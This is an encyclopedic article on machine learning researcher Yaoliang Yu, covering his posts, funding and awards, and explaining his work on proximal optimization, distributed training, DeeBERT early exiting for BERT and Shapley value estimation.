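# Yaoliang Yu: academic career, collaborators and research in machine learning

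## Degrees, posts, awards and funding, 2013 to 2026

Yaoliang Yu is an associate professor of computer science at the University of Waterloo in Ontario, Canada. He studies machine learning, in which programs learn tasks from examples rather than following rules written by people. In much of his work, he designs algorithms that train models quickly and tries to prove mathematically how well they perform. In recent years he has also studied corrupted, copyrighted and private training data. He is also a faculty member of the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto, and holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a federally funded research appointment named after the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR).

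Yu's own *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) is the most complete record of his career and runs to January 2025. He received his PhD in computing science from the University of Alberta in November 2013, specializing in statistical machine learning, with a thesis on fast algorithms for fitting models with a simple structure. He lists no earlier degree, though his publications go back to a 2007 conference paper on locating facial features in 3D images. He was a postdoctoral fellow in Carnegie Mellon University's Machine Learning Department from February 2014 to August 2016. In September 2016 he became an assistant professor at the University of Waterloo's David R. Cheriton School of Computer Science, and Waterloo promoted him to associate professor in July 2021.

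In September 2018 the Vector Institute chose Yu as a faculty affiliate, a two-year appointment looser than membership, according to the University of Waterloo's *Eight CS professors become Vector Institute faculty affiliates* (2018). The institute took 63 affiliates that year from nine Ontario universities and institutions. Yu dates his full membership from September 2019. The technology news site BetaKit, in *Vector Institute, U of T ‘redouble efforts’*, listed him among eight new faculty members, who brought the total to 34.

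Some institutional web pages give slightly different facts, apparently because they are out of date. In December 2025, CIFAR's profile page *Yaoliang Yu* still listed him as an assistant professor, more than four years after his promotion. The newest award there is from 2018 and the newest publication from 2016, so the text probably dates from when he received his Chair. The University of Waterloo's staff page *Yaoliang Yu* calls him an associate professor in the heading and an assistant professor in the paragraph below it. The Vector Institute's profile page *Yaoliang Yu* gives him two postdoctoral years at Carnegie Mellon, apparently rounded down from the about two and a half years in his CV. The CV is the better guide because it gives a month for every post.

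### The Vector Institute and the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs

The Vector Institute is an independent not-for-profit corporation that admits no students and grants no degrees. Its faculty members keep their jobs at their home universities, so Yu can be both a Vector faculty member and a Waterloo professor. The institute opened in March 2017 with commitments of C$135 million over its first five years. The money came from the federal government through CIFAR, the government of Ontario, and companies, of which there are now nearly 40.

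By 2024-25 the Vector Institute had 47 faculty members, 140 faculty affiliates and 649 graduate researchers, according to its *Annual Report 2024-25* (2026). Of the 47 faculty members, 44 held Canada CIFAR AI Chairs. Yu and the seven others who joined the faculty with him in 2019 were all on the list of new Chairs that CIFAR published that December.

The Chairs programme was a response to American technology companies hiring away Canadian AI researchers. In 2017 the federal government put $125 million into a national AI strategy and chose CIFAR to run it. CIFAR set aside $86.5 million of that to recruit and keep researchers, and named the first 29 Chairs in December 2018. According to *CIFAR unveils first cohort of AI chairs* (Mann, 2018), the money was for direct research costs, such as graduate students' salaries and equipment, and a personal stipend for the professor.

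One of the three national AI institutes (Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal or Vector in Toronto) must nominate a researcher for a Chair. International reviewers assess the nomination, and CIFAR funds successful candidates for five years. Yu was in the third cohort, which the University of Waterloo announced on 9 December 2019 in *Shai Ben-David and Yaoliang Yu named to top Canadian chair program* (2019). The cohort added 34 Chairs, bringing the total to 80. In CIFAR's announcement, *Canada’s top international AI talent grows to 80*, Davidson (2019) marked each new Chair as "recruited" or "retained", and Yu was one of the 13 retained. He had already been at Waterloo for three years, so in his case the programme served to keep a researcher in Canada.

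CIFAR granted the first five-year renewals in April 2023, to seven of the earliest Chairs, after a panel reviewed their accomplishments and leadership (Sandusky, 2023, *Canada’s AI leadership strengthened through new and renewed Canada CIFAR AI Chairs*). On 3 July 2025, Brooks (2025), in *New and returning AI talent at CIFAR*, named Yu as one of four Chairs renewed through Vector, with Sheila McIlraith, Nicolas Papernot and Gennady Pekhimenko of the University of Toronto.

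A five-year term from December 2019 would have ended in December 2024, about seven months before the announcement, yet Yu listed the Chair as current in his CV of January 2025. CIFAR announces renewals in batches, so his new term may have started before the announcement. A second term of the standard length would last until about 2030, though CIFAR gave no end date for his. Both of his institutions still listed him as a Chair in 2026, the University of Waterloo in June (*Yaoliang Yu wins 2026 Faculty of Mathematics Golden Jubilee Research Excellence Award*, 2026) and the Vector Institute in July.

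CIFAR did not publish the value of Yu's Chair when it appointed him or when it renewed his appointment, so only averages are available. The first 29 Chairs shared $30 million, a little over $1 million each, and dividing the whole $86.5 million among the 80 Chairs named by the end of 2019 gives nearly the same average. Later awards look smaller. In May 2026 CIFAR appointed or renewed 42 Chairs with $24 million, or about $570,000 each (Davidson, 2026, *Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI Talent*). Yu's awards could be well above or below these averages, but even the lower average is several times the size of any other grant of his with a published amount.

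Yu told Brooks that the Chair had been essential for attracting and keeping good students, and that it gave his group "much more freedom to explore higher-risk projects". He said it also let him host visiting researchers at Vector, which led to collaborations in directions he could not have pursued alone. From the second term he expected more funding and access to new computer clusters. A grant holder is unlikely to complain in the funder's own publication, so this is weak evidence of how well the programme works overall. His point about risk is plausible, though, because the funds are unrestricted, as Liam Paull, a robotics researcher at the Université de Montréal, explained to Brooks (2025) in *Advancing AI research in Canada*. A professor with such money can put a student on an uncertain idea without first persuading a grant panel to fund it.

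The programme's future was in some doubt in the first half of 2026. Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Canada’s AI research program names final batch of professors* that the May awards used up the last of the $162.2 million that CIFAR administers, and that the government had not yet agreed to a request for another $186 million. Elissa Strome, who directs the national strategy at CIFAR, told Hemmadi that all current Chairs had funding until at least March 2027. But in June the government announced a new strategy that will raise the number of Chairs from 143 to nearly 200, according to Education News Canada's *New federal AI strategy emphasizes university research, training and commercialization* (2026).

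### Honours, grants and citations

Yu held a Cheriton Faculty Fellowship, an award within his school at Waterloo, from June 2020 to May 2023. He also lists the Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council of Canada, the main federal funder of university science, among his sponsors, but does not give amounts.

In March 2024 he received an Ontario Early Researcher Award, which the province gives to younger faculty to expand their research teams. The province contributed $100,000 and Waterloo added $50,000, according to the University of Waterloo's *Yaoliang Yu receives Ontario Early Researcher Award*. The money is meant to support one doctoral student, two master's students and a number of undergraduates over five years. Five Waterloo researchers won the award that year. Yu's project is on deep generative models, which learn from data such as photographs and produce new examples that resemble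 it. When he became a Chair in 2019, Mark Giesbrecht, then the school's director, had singled out his contribution to deep generative modelling.

Yu's most recent honour is the Faculty of Mathematics Golden Jubilee Research Excellence Award, which Waterloo announced on 22 June 2026. The faculty created the award in 2017 to mark its fiftieth anniversary. It carries $2,500 and goes to early- and mid-career faculty members; Yu won in the mid-career category. Raouf Boutaba, who now directs the Cheriton School, praised Yu's contributions to "secure, private and interpretable AI systems" and gave particular weight to his recent work on trustworthiness, a different emphasis from Giesbrecht's seven years earlier.

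According to the Vector profile, Yu also won a Canadian prize for his doctoral dissertation in 2015, was recognized as a top reviewer for two leading machine learning conferences in 2018, and received a distinguished paper award in 2020 from SIGSOFT, the software engineering group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM).

Using Google Scholar data, the University of Waterloo reported that Yu had more than 4,000 citations and an h-index of 31 in March 2024, and more than 5,900 citations and an h-index of 37 by June 2026.

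The h-index is meant to measure both output and influence in a single number. It is the largest number h for which a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each, so Yu's h-index of 37 means that 37 of his papers have at least 37 citations each. The index does not reflect how far a paper exceeds that threshold. An h-index of 37 requires only 37 × 37 = 1,369 citations, less than a quarter of Yu's total. The rest are additional citations to those 37 papers and citations to his other papers.

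In both numbers, every co-author gets full credit for a paper's citations, and nearly all of Yu's papers have co-authors. The numbers also vary greatly between fields, and machine learning is a large field that publishes quickly. They are a reasonable sign that other researchers use his work and that the use is growing, but readers cannot tell from them which ideas were his or whether the results hold up. By January 2025 he had listed 14 journal articles and 70 papers in refereed conference proceedings. This balance is normal in machine learning, where the leading conferences carry as much prestige as journals do elsewhere.

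### Teaching and service

At Waterloo, Yu has most often taught the introduction to machine learning (seven times by January 2025) and a graduate course on optimization for data science (four times). He has also taught undergraduate courses in algorithms and computational linear algebra, and one-off graduate courses on deep learning theory, causal inference and diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise step by step. He has posted his lecture notes for most of these courses online.

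Yu regularly serves as an area chair for the field's three main conferences: the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). An area chair oversees the reviewers for a batch of submitted papers and recommends which ones to accept. He does similar work for journals, as an action editor of *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* and an associate editor of *ACM Transactions on Probabilistic Machine Learning*.

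### How a computer trains a model

Most of the research behind these posts and prizes starts from the same procedure. A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. A loss function measures, as a single number, how badly the model fits its training data, and training tries to reduce that number. The gradient is the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises the loss fastest, so the computer takes a small step the opposite way, recalculates the gradient, and repeats this many times. Suppose the model is w × x, with a single parameter w, and the only training example pairs x = 2 with the answer 6. At w = 1 the model's answer is 2, the squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16, and the gradient is 2 × 2 × (2 − 6) = −16. Because the gradient is negative, the loss falls as w grows. Subtracting a tenth of the gradient from w raises it to 2.6 and cuts the loss to 0.64, and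 further steps bring w closer to 3, where the loss is zero.

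## Optimization research at Alberta and Carnegie Mellon

Gradient steps like these work well when the only goal is to fit the training data. Researchers often also want the parameters to have a simple structure, such as many zeros, because a model with few nonzero parameters is easier to interpret and less likely to fit chance patterns in its training data. To get that structure, they add a penalty, or regularizer, to the loss and minimize the sum. Yu's doctoral thesis, *Fast Gradient Algorithms for Structured Sparsity* (2014), is about doing this quickly when the penalty is complicated. Dale Schuurmans and Csaba Szepesvári supervised it at the University of Alberta, and it won the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Association's 2015 dissertation award.

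### The proximal map

The penalty usually used to make some parameters exactly zero is the l1 norm, the sum of the parameters' absolute values. It has a kink wherever a parameter is zero, so it has no gradient there. The subgradient method instead uses the slope of any line that touches the function at the kink and never rises above it, but this method is slow, needing on the order of 1/ε² steps to get within ε of the lowest possible value.

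The proximal gradient method is faster because it handles the loss and the penalty separately. It first takes a gradient step on the loss alone, which leads to some point z. Then it applies the proximal map of the penalty f, which moves z to the best compromise between staying close to z and having a small penalty:

prox(z) = the point w that minimizes ½‖w − z‖² + f(w)

Here ‖w − z‖ is the ordinary distance between w and z. During training, f is also multiplied by the size of the gradient step. For an l1 penalty of weight 1, the map is easy to compute. It moves each parameter one unit towards zero, and any parameter less than one unit away becomes exactly zero. The method takes on the order of 1/ε steps, and an accelerated version, which extrapolates from the last two points, takes on the order of 1/√ε. Ignoring constants, an accuracy of 0.01 takes 10,000 steps with the slope method, 100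 with the proximal map and 10 with acceleration.

These savings disappear if the proximal map is slow to compute, as it is for many useful penalties. The overlapping group lasso penalizes groups of parameters that share members, so that whole groups drop out of the model together. The graph-guided fused lasso penalizes differences between parameters that are neighbours in a network, such as related genes. Neither has a proximal map that is easy to compute in general. For some matrix penalties the map has a formula, but the time needed to compute it grows with the cube of the matrix's size. In his thesis, Yu addresses each kind of difficulty with a different method.

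### Applying simple penalties in turn

Many complicated penalties are sums of simple ones whose maps are easy to compute, but applying those maps one after another does not, in general, give the map of the sum. For example, if a single parameter is at 12 and the penalty ½w² is counted twice, the total penalty is w². The map of ½w² halves its input, so applying it twice gives 3, but the point that minimizes ½(w − 12)² + w² is 4.

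For some pairs of penalties, though, the shortcut is exact. Suppose the point is (3, 4) and the two penalties, each with weight 1, are the l1 norm and a group l2 penalty equal to the point's distance from the origin. The l1 map gives (2, 3). The group map then moves that point one unit straight towards the origin. Since (2, 3) is √13 ≈ 3.61 from the origin, this multiplies both coordinates by 1 − 1/3.61 ≈ 0.72 and gives about (1.45, 2.17). This is the minimizer for both penalties together, because the slopes of the distance term, the l1 norm and the group penalty add up to zero in each coordinate. They are 1.45 − 3, 1 and 0.55 in the first coordinate, and 2.17 − 4, 1 and 0.83 in the second.

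The order matters. Applying the group map first gives (2.4, 3.2) and then (1.4, 2.2), which is close to, but not equal to, the minimizer.

Yu proved a condition that explains the difference. Applying the map of a penalty g and then the map of a penalty f is exact if every slope of g at a point is still a slope of g after the map of f moves that point. The slopes of the l1 norm depend only on the signs of the parameters, which the group map does not flip. The slope of the group penalty depends on the point's direction from the origin, which the l1 map usually changes.

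Using this condition, Yu recovered several results that other researchers had proved case by case, and found new ones. One known result is that when groups form a tree, meaning any two are either nested or separate, the computer can apply the group maps one by one, from the smallest groups to the largest. Yu pointed out that this result is limited, because a tree has at most twice as many groups as parameters and can express little more than groups that do not overlap.

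He also asked which penalties f can go second after any first penalty that doubles when the parameters double. With two or more parameters, these are exactly the penalties that depend only on the distance from the origin and never fall as it grows. Yu had not expected it, but the same class appears in kernel methods, which fit models in spaces that can have infinitely many dimensions. The representer theorem says that with a penalty from this class, some best solution is always a weighted combination of the training examples, so the computer only has to find one weight per example.

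Yu published the decomposition results in *On Decomposing the Proximal Map*, which he wrote alone. According to his CV, NeurIPS selected it in 2013 as one of 20 oral presentations from 1,420 submissions. The work on kernel methods appeared at ICML the same year as *Characterizing the Representer Theorem*, whose co-authors included both his supervisors.

### Averaging the maps

When the maps cannot be chained, Yu's second remedy is an approximation for penalties that are weighted averages of simple penalties. The computer applies each simple penalty's map to the same point and uses the weighted average of the results in place of the full penalty's map.

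Averaging the proximal maps of two penalties does not always give the proximal map of the averaged penalty. Let one penalty be |w| and the other be w for positive w and zero otherwise, with equal weights. At −0.5, the first penalty's map gives 0 and the second's gives −0.5, so their average is −0.25. The map of the averaged penalty gives 0.

Yu justified the shortcut with the proximal average, a function from convex analysis whose proximal map is exactly the average of the separate maps. Using the shortcut therefore means solving a slightly different problem exactly. If no penalty changes by more than M per unit of distance, the proximal average is never above the true penalty and at most ηM²/2 below it, where η is the step size, so small enough steps give any accuracy the user wants.

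The standard alternative was smoothing, which rounds off the kinks so that ordinary accelerated gradient steps apply. Let L measure how fast the gradient of the loss can change. For the same accuracy, smoothing needs a number of steps proportional to

√(L + M²/2ε) × √(1/ε)

and the proximal average needs a number proportional to

√(max{L, M²/2ε}) × √(1/ε)

Each step takes the same amount of computation in both methods. The improvement is small. The larger of two positive numbers is at least half their sum, so the bound falls by a factor of at most √2, or about 1.4, and by almost nothing when ε is very small. For very small ε, the number of steps in both methods grows like 1/ε, not 1/√ε, so the approximation loses much of the benefit of acceleration. Yu called the improvement "secondary" and thought the work more interesting as proof that there are good alternatives to smoothing. His method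 also has two limits that smoothing does not: it cannot handle hard constraints on the parameters, and the value of the proximal average can be difficult to compute.

He tested the method against smoothing on artificial data. For the overlapping group lasso, he generated 5,000 examples with 4,510 parameters in 50 groups of 100, with each group sharing 10 parameters with the next. For the graph-guided fused lasso, he used 5,000 examples and 1,000 parameters, and linked parameters whose features were strongly correlated. He ran each comparison at three accuracy settings, with and without acceleration.

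The proximal average reduced the objective in fewer steps than smoothing in all of these comparisons. On the group lasso, the gap was widest at the middle setting, where L and M²/2ε are equal and the theory predicts the largest gain. Yu plotted progress per step and gave no running times, which is reasonable when the steps take the same time. The tests support the theory, but they do not show how much time a user would save on real data. He published this part at NeurIPS 2013 as *Better Approximation and Faster Algorithm Using the Proximal Average*, again as sole author.

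### Replacing the map with a cheaper operation

Yu's third remedy avoids the proximal map. His main example is matrix completion, which is used to recommend films. The data form a table with a row for each user and a column for each film, and most of the ratings are missing. To fill the gaps, researchers assume that a few factors explain most people's tastes, so that the table is close to a product of two thin matrices. The trace norm is a penalty that favours such tables. It is the sum of the table's singular values, which measure how strongly each factor contributes. Computing its proximal map requires all the singular values at every step, which takes about n³ operations for an n by n table.

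The generalized conditional gradient method extends an algorithm that Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published in 1956. In each step, the method uses the gradient of the loss to find the building block that would reduce the loss fastest, then mixes some of it into the current solution. Finding the block means computing the polar of the penalty. For a penalty κ and a gradient g, the polar is the largest value of ⟨a, g⟩ among all a with κ(a) ≤ 1, where ⟨a, g⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds up the products. For the l1 norm, the polar is the largest absolute value among the entries of g, so each step brings in at most one new parameter. For the trace norm, it is the largest singular value alone, which takes about n² operations to compute. With n = 10,000, that is 100 million operations compared with a trillion, again leaving out constants.

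These steps take less computation but make slower progress. After t steps the error is on the order of 1/t, the same as for the plain proximal gradient method, while the accelerated version reaches 1/t². To compensate, Yu added a local search. After each step, the computer writes the table as a product of two thin matrices and adjusts both directly. This problem can have several local minima, so the search may not find the best point. But it starts from the result of the ordinary step and accepts only improvements, so the 1/t guarantee still holds. Yu could not prove that the search speeds the method up, though in his experiments the method was usually much faster with it.

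He tested the method on three sizes of MovieLens, a standard collection of film ratings from 1 to 5. The smallest set has 100,000 ratings by 943 users of 1,682 films, and the middle one has a million ratings by 6,040 users. The largest has 10 million ratings by 69,878 users of 10,677 films, which covers about 1.3% of the possible user-film pairs. He trained on a random half of each user's ratings and measured the error on the other half.

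On all three data sets, his method reduced the objective in much less computing time than three competing solvers and reached a similar or lower test error sooner. The closest competitor also used a local search, so the search probably accounts for much of the lead. Yu chose the penalty weight by looking at the test error, which makes the reported errors look a little too low but matters less for comparing speed. The method was also faster in two other tests, one on artificial data with 100 classes and one on predicting the exam scores of 15,362 students at 139 schools.

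The thesis experiments left out the accelerated proximal gradient method, which Yu considered much too slow on these problems. The omission was significant because the argument for using the polar depends on outperforming the proximal map. Yu, Zhang and Schuurmans made the comparison in the journal version, *Generalized Conditional Gradient for Sparse Estimation* (2014), and found that their method can be significantly faster in total time on large problems, even though it needs more steps. They also extended it to the overlapping group lasso, where they compute the polar by solving a fairly simple linear program.

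Yu based this chapter of the thesis on *Accelerated Training for Matrix-Norm Regularization*, a 2012 NeurIPS paper written with Xinhua Zhang and Schuurmans. Zhang, then at the research institute National ICT Australia, was first author. The journal version came out in 2017, with Yu as first author. It includes much of *Polar Operators for Structured Sparse Estimation* (2013), which the three also wrote together.

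Yu also worked with Schuurmans and Szepesvári on research outside his thesis. He had published with both since 2009, and he wrote two papers with Schuurmans on robust regression, which limits the influence of bad data points when fitting a model. Yu lists these papers on his CV under "Robustness", along with his later research on data poisoning.

### Carnegie Mellon and Petuum

At Carnegie Mellon, Yu worked with Eric Xing. Xing had co-authored the 2012 paper that applied smoothing to the overlapping group lasso and the graph-guided fused lasso, and Yu had already used that method as his benchmark. Xing's group was also working on another obstacle to fast training, which was that models and datasets had become too large for a single computer.

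The group built Petuum, a system for training many kinds of models on a cluster of machines. *Petuum* (Xing, Ho and colleagues, 2013) described the design, and the journal version appeared in 2015. The first version dates from two months before Yu arrived, so he joined a project that was already under way. He is the last of ten authors on the journal version.

Petuum can divide training among machines in two ways. In data parallelism, each machine computes an update from its part of the training data, and the system adds the updates together. This works because the examples are assumed to be independent. In model parallelism, each machine updates a different part of the parameters, which is riskier because parameters often depend on each other and two machines may both correct the same error. Petuum's scheduler can therefore pick parameters that depend only weakly on each other. It can also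 give priority to those that are still far from their final values.

The machines share the parameters through a parameter server, which stores the current values. If every machine had to wait for the latest values before each step, much of the time would be spent on communication. Petuum therefore lets machines use slightly outdated values, up to a fixed limit. This works for training because later steps correct small errors, whereas one wrong operation in a database can spoil the result.

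The one-parameter model from the previous section shows why training can tolerate some outdated updates but needs a limit on them. Its loss is zero at w = 3, and the first step took w from 1 to 2.6. Suppose a second machine has not seen that step and sends the same update, based on w = 1. Then w overshoots to 4.2 and the loss rises from 0.64 to 5.76. The next step with an up-to-date gradient brings w back to 3.24 and the loss down to 0.23. But if a third machine had also sent the old update, w would have reached 5.8 and the loss 31.36, almost twice its starting value of 16.

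Xing and colleagues tested Petuum on five kinds of programs, including topic models, matrix factorization and deep learning. They reported that it ran much faster than well-known implementations and handled considerably larger models. They intended it for clusters of 10 to 100 machines, which many research groups could afford. The project's deep learning component was called Poseidon. According to *Strategies and Principles of Distributed Machine Learning on Big Data* (2015), it spread the work of Caffe, a popular program for training neural networks on one machine, over graphics processors (GPUs) in a cluster, so that Caffe's users did not have to learn a new tool.

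Petuum has fallen out of use. Most developers of large neural networks now use frameworks such as PyTorch and JAX. They train on closely connected GPUs or similar chips, which usually combine their gradients at every step instead of working with outdated parameters. They still split both the data and the model across machines, as Petuum did.

Yu also applied his thesis research to computer clusters. With Xing and three others, he wrote *Distributed Proximal Gradient Algorithm for Partially Asynchronous Computer Clusters*, first published in 2016, which runs the proximal gradient method on machines that do not wait for each other at every step. He returned to proximal maps at Waterloo, where he used them to train neural networks with low-precision parameters.

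Yu also worked on video at Carnegie Mellon. Between 2015 and 2017, Yu published several papers with Xiaojun Chang, Xing and others on detecting complex events in long, unedited videos, including events for which the system has no training examples.

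## Students, collaborators and joint work at Waterloo

At Waterloo, Yu has done much of his research with students, who are often first authors on the papers. By March 2024 he had supervised or co-supervised ten doctoral, six master's and nine undergraduate students, according to the university's notice of his Ontario award.

Two public lists together name seven of Yu's doctoral students. The Mathematics Genealogy Project, a database of who supervised whom, lists only Priyank Jaini and Guojun Zhang and is clearly incomplete. Yu's May 2024 CV lists five others but omits these two, so it seems to cover only current and very recent students.

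| Student | Known supervisors | Research with Yu | Doctorate and later post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priyank Jaini | Pascal Poupart and Yu | Generative models | Finished December 2019; Google DeepMind since November 2021 |
| Guojun Zhang | Yu | Minimax games | Finished 2021 |
| Zeou Hu | Yu | Federated learning | Began September 2018 |
| Yiwei Lu | Yu and Sun Sun | Data poisoning, low-precision networks | Began September 2020; University of Ottawa since September 2025 |
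| Dihong Jiang | Yu and Sun Sun | Generative models, privacy | Began September 2020 |
| Saber Malekmohammadi | Yu | Federated learning | Began January 2021 |
| Haoye Lu | Yu | Learning with several objectives, generative models | Began September 2021 |

Ji Xin and Tim Dockhorn may be two of the missing three. Both wrote several papers with Yu, and his CV has a star beside their names, apparently to mark them as students. But the star does not show who supervised them, and neither is on either list.

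Jaini spent almost two years as a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Amsterdam before joining Google DeepMind in Toronto. Lu is an assistant professor at the University of Ottawa, according to his staff page, and directs the Safe ML Lab there. He is also a Vector faculty affiliate, as Yu was in 2018.

Yu's regular collaborators at Waterloo include Poupart, who worked with him on games and generative models, and Jimmy Lin, who worked with him on language processing. Outside Waterloo, he has worked with Weida Li of the National University of Singapore on Shapley values and with Vahid Partovi Nia on low-precision networks. His 2020 software engineering prize was for work with Lin Tan and others on how much training results vary from run to run.

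### DeeBERT

In *DeeBERT* (2020), Xin, Tang, Jaejun Lee, Yu and Lin modified BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, so that easy texts could skip its later layers. Researchers adapt the model to tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive. BERT normally passes every text, easy or hard, through all its layers (12 in the smaller standard version) before a classifier gives the answer.

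They added a small classifier after each layer. They first trained BERT and its final classifier for the task as usual, then froze those parameters and trained only the new classifiers, so that the early exits could not make the final answer worse.

When a text comes in, the computer runs the first layer, and the classifier there gives a probability p for each possible answer. The computer then calculates the entropy of these probabilities, which measures how uncertain the classifier is:

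entropy = −(sum of p × log p over all answers)

If the entropy is below a threshold chosen by the user, the computer returns the most probable answer and skips the remaining layers. Otherwise it runs the next layer and repeats the test, continuing to the last layer if necessary.

With a threshold of 0.2 and two possible answers, probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 have an entropy of about 0.10, so processing stops. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 have an entropy of about 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69, so it continues. A higher threshold saves more time but causes more mistakes, since an early classifier can assign a high probability to a wrong answer. Users can change the threshold without retraining the model, and the code that Xin and colleagues released includes a script for comparing several settings.

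Xin and colleagues reported that the method saved up to about 40% of the running time with minimal loss of quality. A 40% saving means that a text leaves a 12-layer model after about seven layers on average, if the small classifiers take almost no time. Savings depend on how many of the texts are easy.

Xin continued this work with Yu and Lin, applying early exiting to document ranking in 2020. In 2021 they published BERxiT, which improved the training and extended early exiting to tasks where the answer is a number. The entropy test does not work for those tasks because the model outputs a single number rather than probabilities.

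DeeBERT was one of the first early-exit methods for BERT, but the University of Waterloo overstates its priority by calling it the first dynamic early exiting architecture. BranchyNet had already used early exits with an entropy threshold for image recognition in 2016. Xin posted the DeeBERT paper on 27 April 2020, and *FastBERT* (2020) had come out earlier that month. FastBERT also has a classifier after each layer, but trains the early ones to imitate the last. It ran two to three times as fast as BERT without losing accuracy, and *FastBERT* claims to have introduced adaptive inference to language processing. The two groups probably worked independently.

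Researchers are still working on early exiting. *Beyond Greedy Exits* (2025), on making exit decisions more reliable, cites both DeeBERT and BranchyNet. Much of the recent work is on models that generate text. Early exiting is harder in these models because they make a new prediction for every token (a word or part of a word), and errors from early exits can build up.

Newer models also seem able to skip fewer layers. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) tested several generations of models with an ideal exit rule, which is given in advance the similarity between each layer's output and the final layer's. They allowed accuracy to fall by up to five percentage points. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Meta's Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) could skip 4.7% of its layers on average, and its successor Llama 3 (8 billion)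 only 0.2%. An open model from OpenAI with 20 billion parameters was an exception and could skip 7.3%.

Wei and colleagues used only 100 questions per test, so their accuracy figures are rough. They found that models with more than 20 billion parameters tend to be better suited to early exiting. Developers can also retrain a model to exit earlier, but this takes extra computation. These results suggest that early exiting saves little time in many recent models unless they are retrained. Waterloo nonetheless describes DeeBERT as widely used to speed up large language models, and the idea has clearly influenced research.

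### Estimating Shapley values

Yu's work with Weida Li is about how to divide credit for a model's accuracy among its training examples, or credit for a prediction among the features of the input, such as a patient's age. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in game theory in the 1950s, is a rule for dividing a joint result among players. Here the players are the examples or the features.

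Let U(S) be the result that a group S of players achieves without the others, such as the accuracy of a model trained only on those examples. With n players in total and s players in S, the Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ = sum over all groups S without i of [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [U(S with i) − U(S)]

The second bracket is what player i adds by joining S. The weights in the first bracket make φᵢ the average of what i adds over all possible orders in which the players can join one at a time.

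Suppose two players score 60 and 40 alone and 80 together. The first player adds 60 when joining first and 80 − 40 = 40 when joining second, which averages to 50. The second player adds 40 or 80 − 60 = 20, which averages to 30. The shares add up to 80.

Calculating the values exactly requires the result of every possible group of players, and each new player doubles the number of groups. Twenty players form about a million groups, and 1,000 players form more than 10³⁰⁰. When the players are training examples, evaluating each group can require training another model. Researchers therefore evaluate a random sample of groups and estimate the values from it.

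The Shapley value belongs to a family called probabilistic values, which differ only in their weights. The Banzhaf value, for example, gives every group the same weight. With three players, the Shapley weights are 1/3 for joining an empty group, 1/6 for joining either single player and 1/3 for joining both. The Banzhaf weights are all 1/4.

Before 2024, the general method for this family needed on the order of n² log n evaluations. It compared a group with and without one player, so each pair of evaluations gave information about only that player. In *Faster Approximation of Probabilistic and Distributional Values via Least Squares* (ICLR 2024), Li and Yu use each evaluation for many players. For each player, they average the results of the sampled groups that contain that player. With the right sampling probabilities, these averages, after scaling, equal the true values plus a constant that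 is the same for every player. Li and Yu also add a dummy player who never changes any result. The dummy's true value is zero, so subtracting its average from the others removes the constant.

This takes on the order of n log n evaluations for many values, including the Banzhaf value. For the Shapley value, Li and Yu proved only a bound of n(log n)³. Ignoring constants, that is about 330,000 evaluations for 1,000 players, compared with 6,900 for n log n. Waterloo's summary of the paper is therefore too broad when it gives n log n for all the values used in practice.

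An example's value can change a lot when the rest of the dataset changes, which makes it a weaker measure of data quality. Averaging the value over many datasets from the same source is an alternative, but it takes even more computation. Li and Yu also trained a model to predict these averages directly, including for examples it was not trained on.

Later that year, Li and Yu's *One Sample Fits All* (NeurIPS 2024) estimated every probabilistic value from one set of samples. The simple method of reweighting samples collected for one value to estimate another can involve very large correction factors. With 24 players, reweighting from the Banzhaf to the Shapley value can multiply a single result, and any sampling error in it, by 2²⁴/24, or about 700,000.

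Li and Yu avoided this by storing, for each player and each group size, the average result of groups with the player and the average result of groups without. Any probabilistic value is a weighted sum of differences between these averages, with no weight above 1. Every sampled group either contains a given player or does not, so each evaluation updates the estimates for all players.

The method needs on the order of n log n evaluations, both on average over the family and for the Shapley value. It is slower for some members, such as the Banzhaf value, unless the user tunes the sampling for that value. It also must store about n² numbers, or about a trillion for a million training examples.

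Estimating the whole family at once also addresses an objection to using Shapley values as explanations. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies a certain set of axioms, one of which requires the shares to add up to the total. That requirement makes sense when people divide money, but an explanation does not obviously need it, and other weights sometimes give better results. No single choice is best for every task, so the axioms do not settle which value to use. Li and Yu therefore estimate many values and keep the one that performs best on the task.

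This is a good reply when there is a test to choose by, such as whether a model improves after its developers remove the lowest-valued examples. It is less helpful when someone only wants to know why a model made a prediction, because there may be no such test. Whatever the weights, the meaning of the values also depends on how researchers define U, as *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) notes. When valuing features, for example, they must decide what the model would predict without a patient's age, and different answers can give different shares.

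The most recent paper, *Adalina* (Li, Yu and Low, ICML 2026), removed the factor log n. It proved that, for the commonly used values, the number of evaluations and the memory need only grow in proportion to n. The logarithm arose in earlier proofs because they bounded the error for each player separately and then added up n chances of failure. *Adalina* avoids it by bounding the error of the whole list at once.

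Part of the advance is therefore a better proof, which also applies to older methods. It shows that a version of kernelSHAP, a popular estimator of Shapley values, already needed only a linear number of evaluations. The new algorithm reduces the error further by subtracting a running average of the results from each one, which makes the estimates less noisy without changing the true shares. The main term in the error bound contains the average square of the results. If accuracies vary by about 0.05 around 0.8, the subtraction reduces that average square from about 0.64 to 0.0025.

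The guarantee has two settings, ε and δ. For the Shapley value and others with symmetric weights, the chance that the estimated list is at a distance of ε or more from the true list is at most δ after

36 × n × D × C² / ε² × log(4/δ)

evaluations. Here C is the largest size U can have, and D depends on the weights. For the Shapley value, D is never more than π², or about 9.9. Doubling the number of players doubles the cost, and halving ε quadruples it.

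This worst-case bound is large. If U lies between −1 and 1, getting an error below 0.1 with 95% probability could take about 156,000 evaluations per player. Even that error may be too big to be useful. If 1,000 examples share a total of 1 equally, a list of zeros would meet the target because it is only about 0.03 from the true list.

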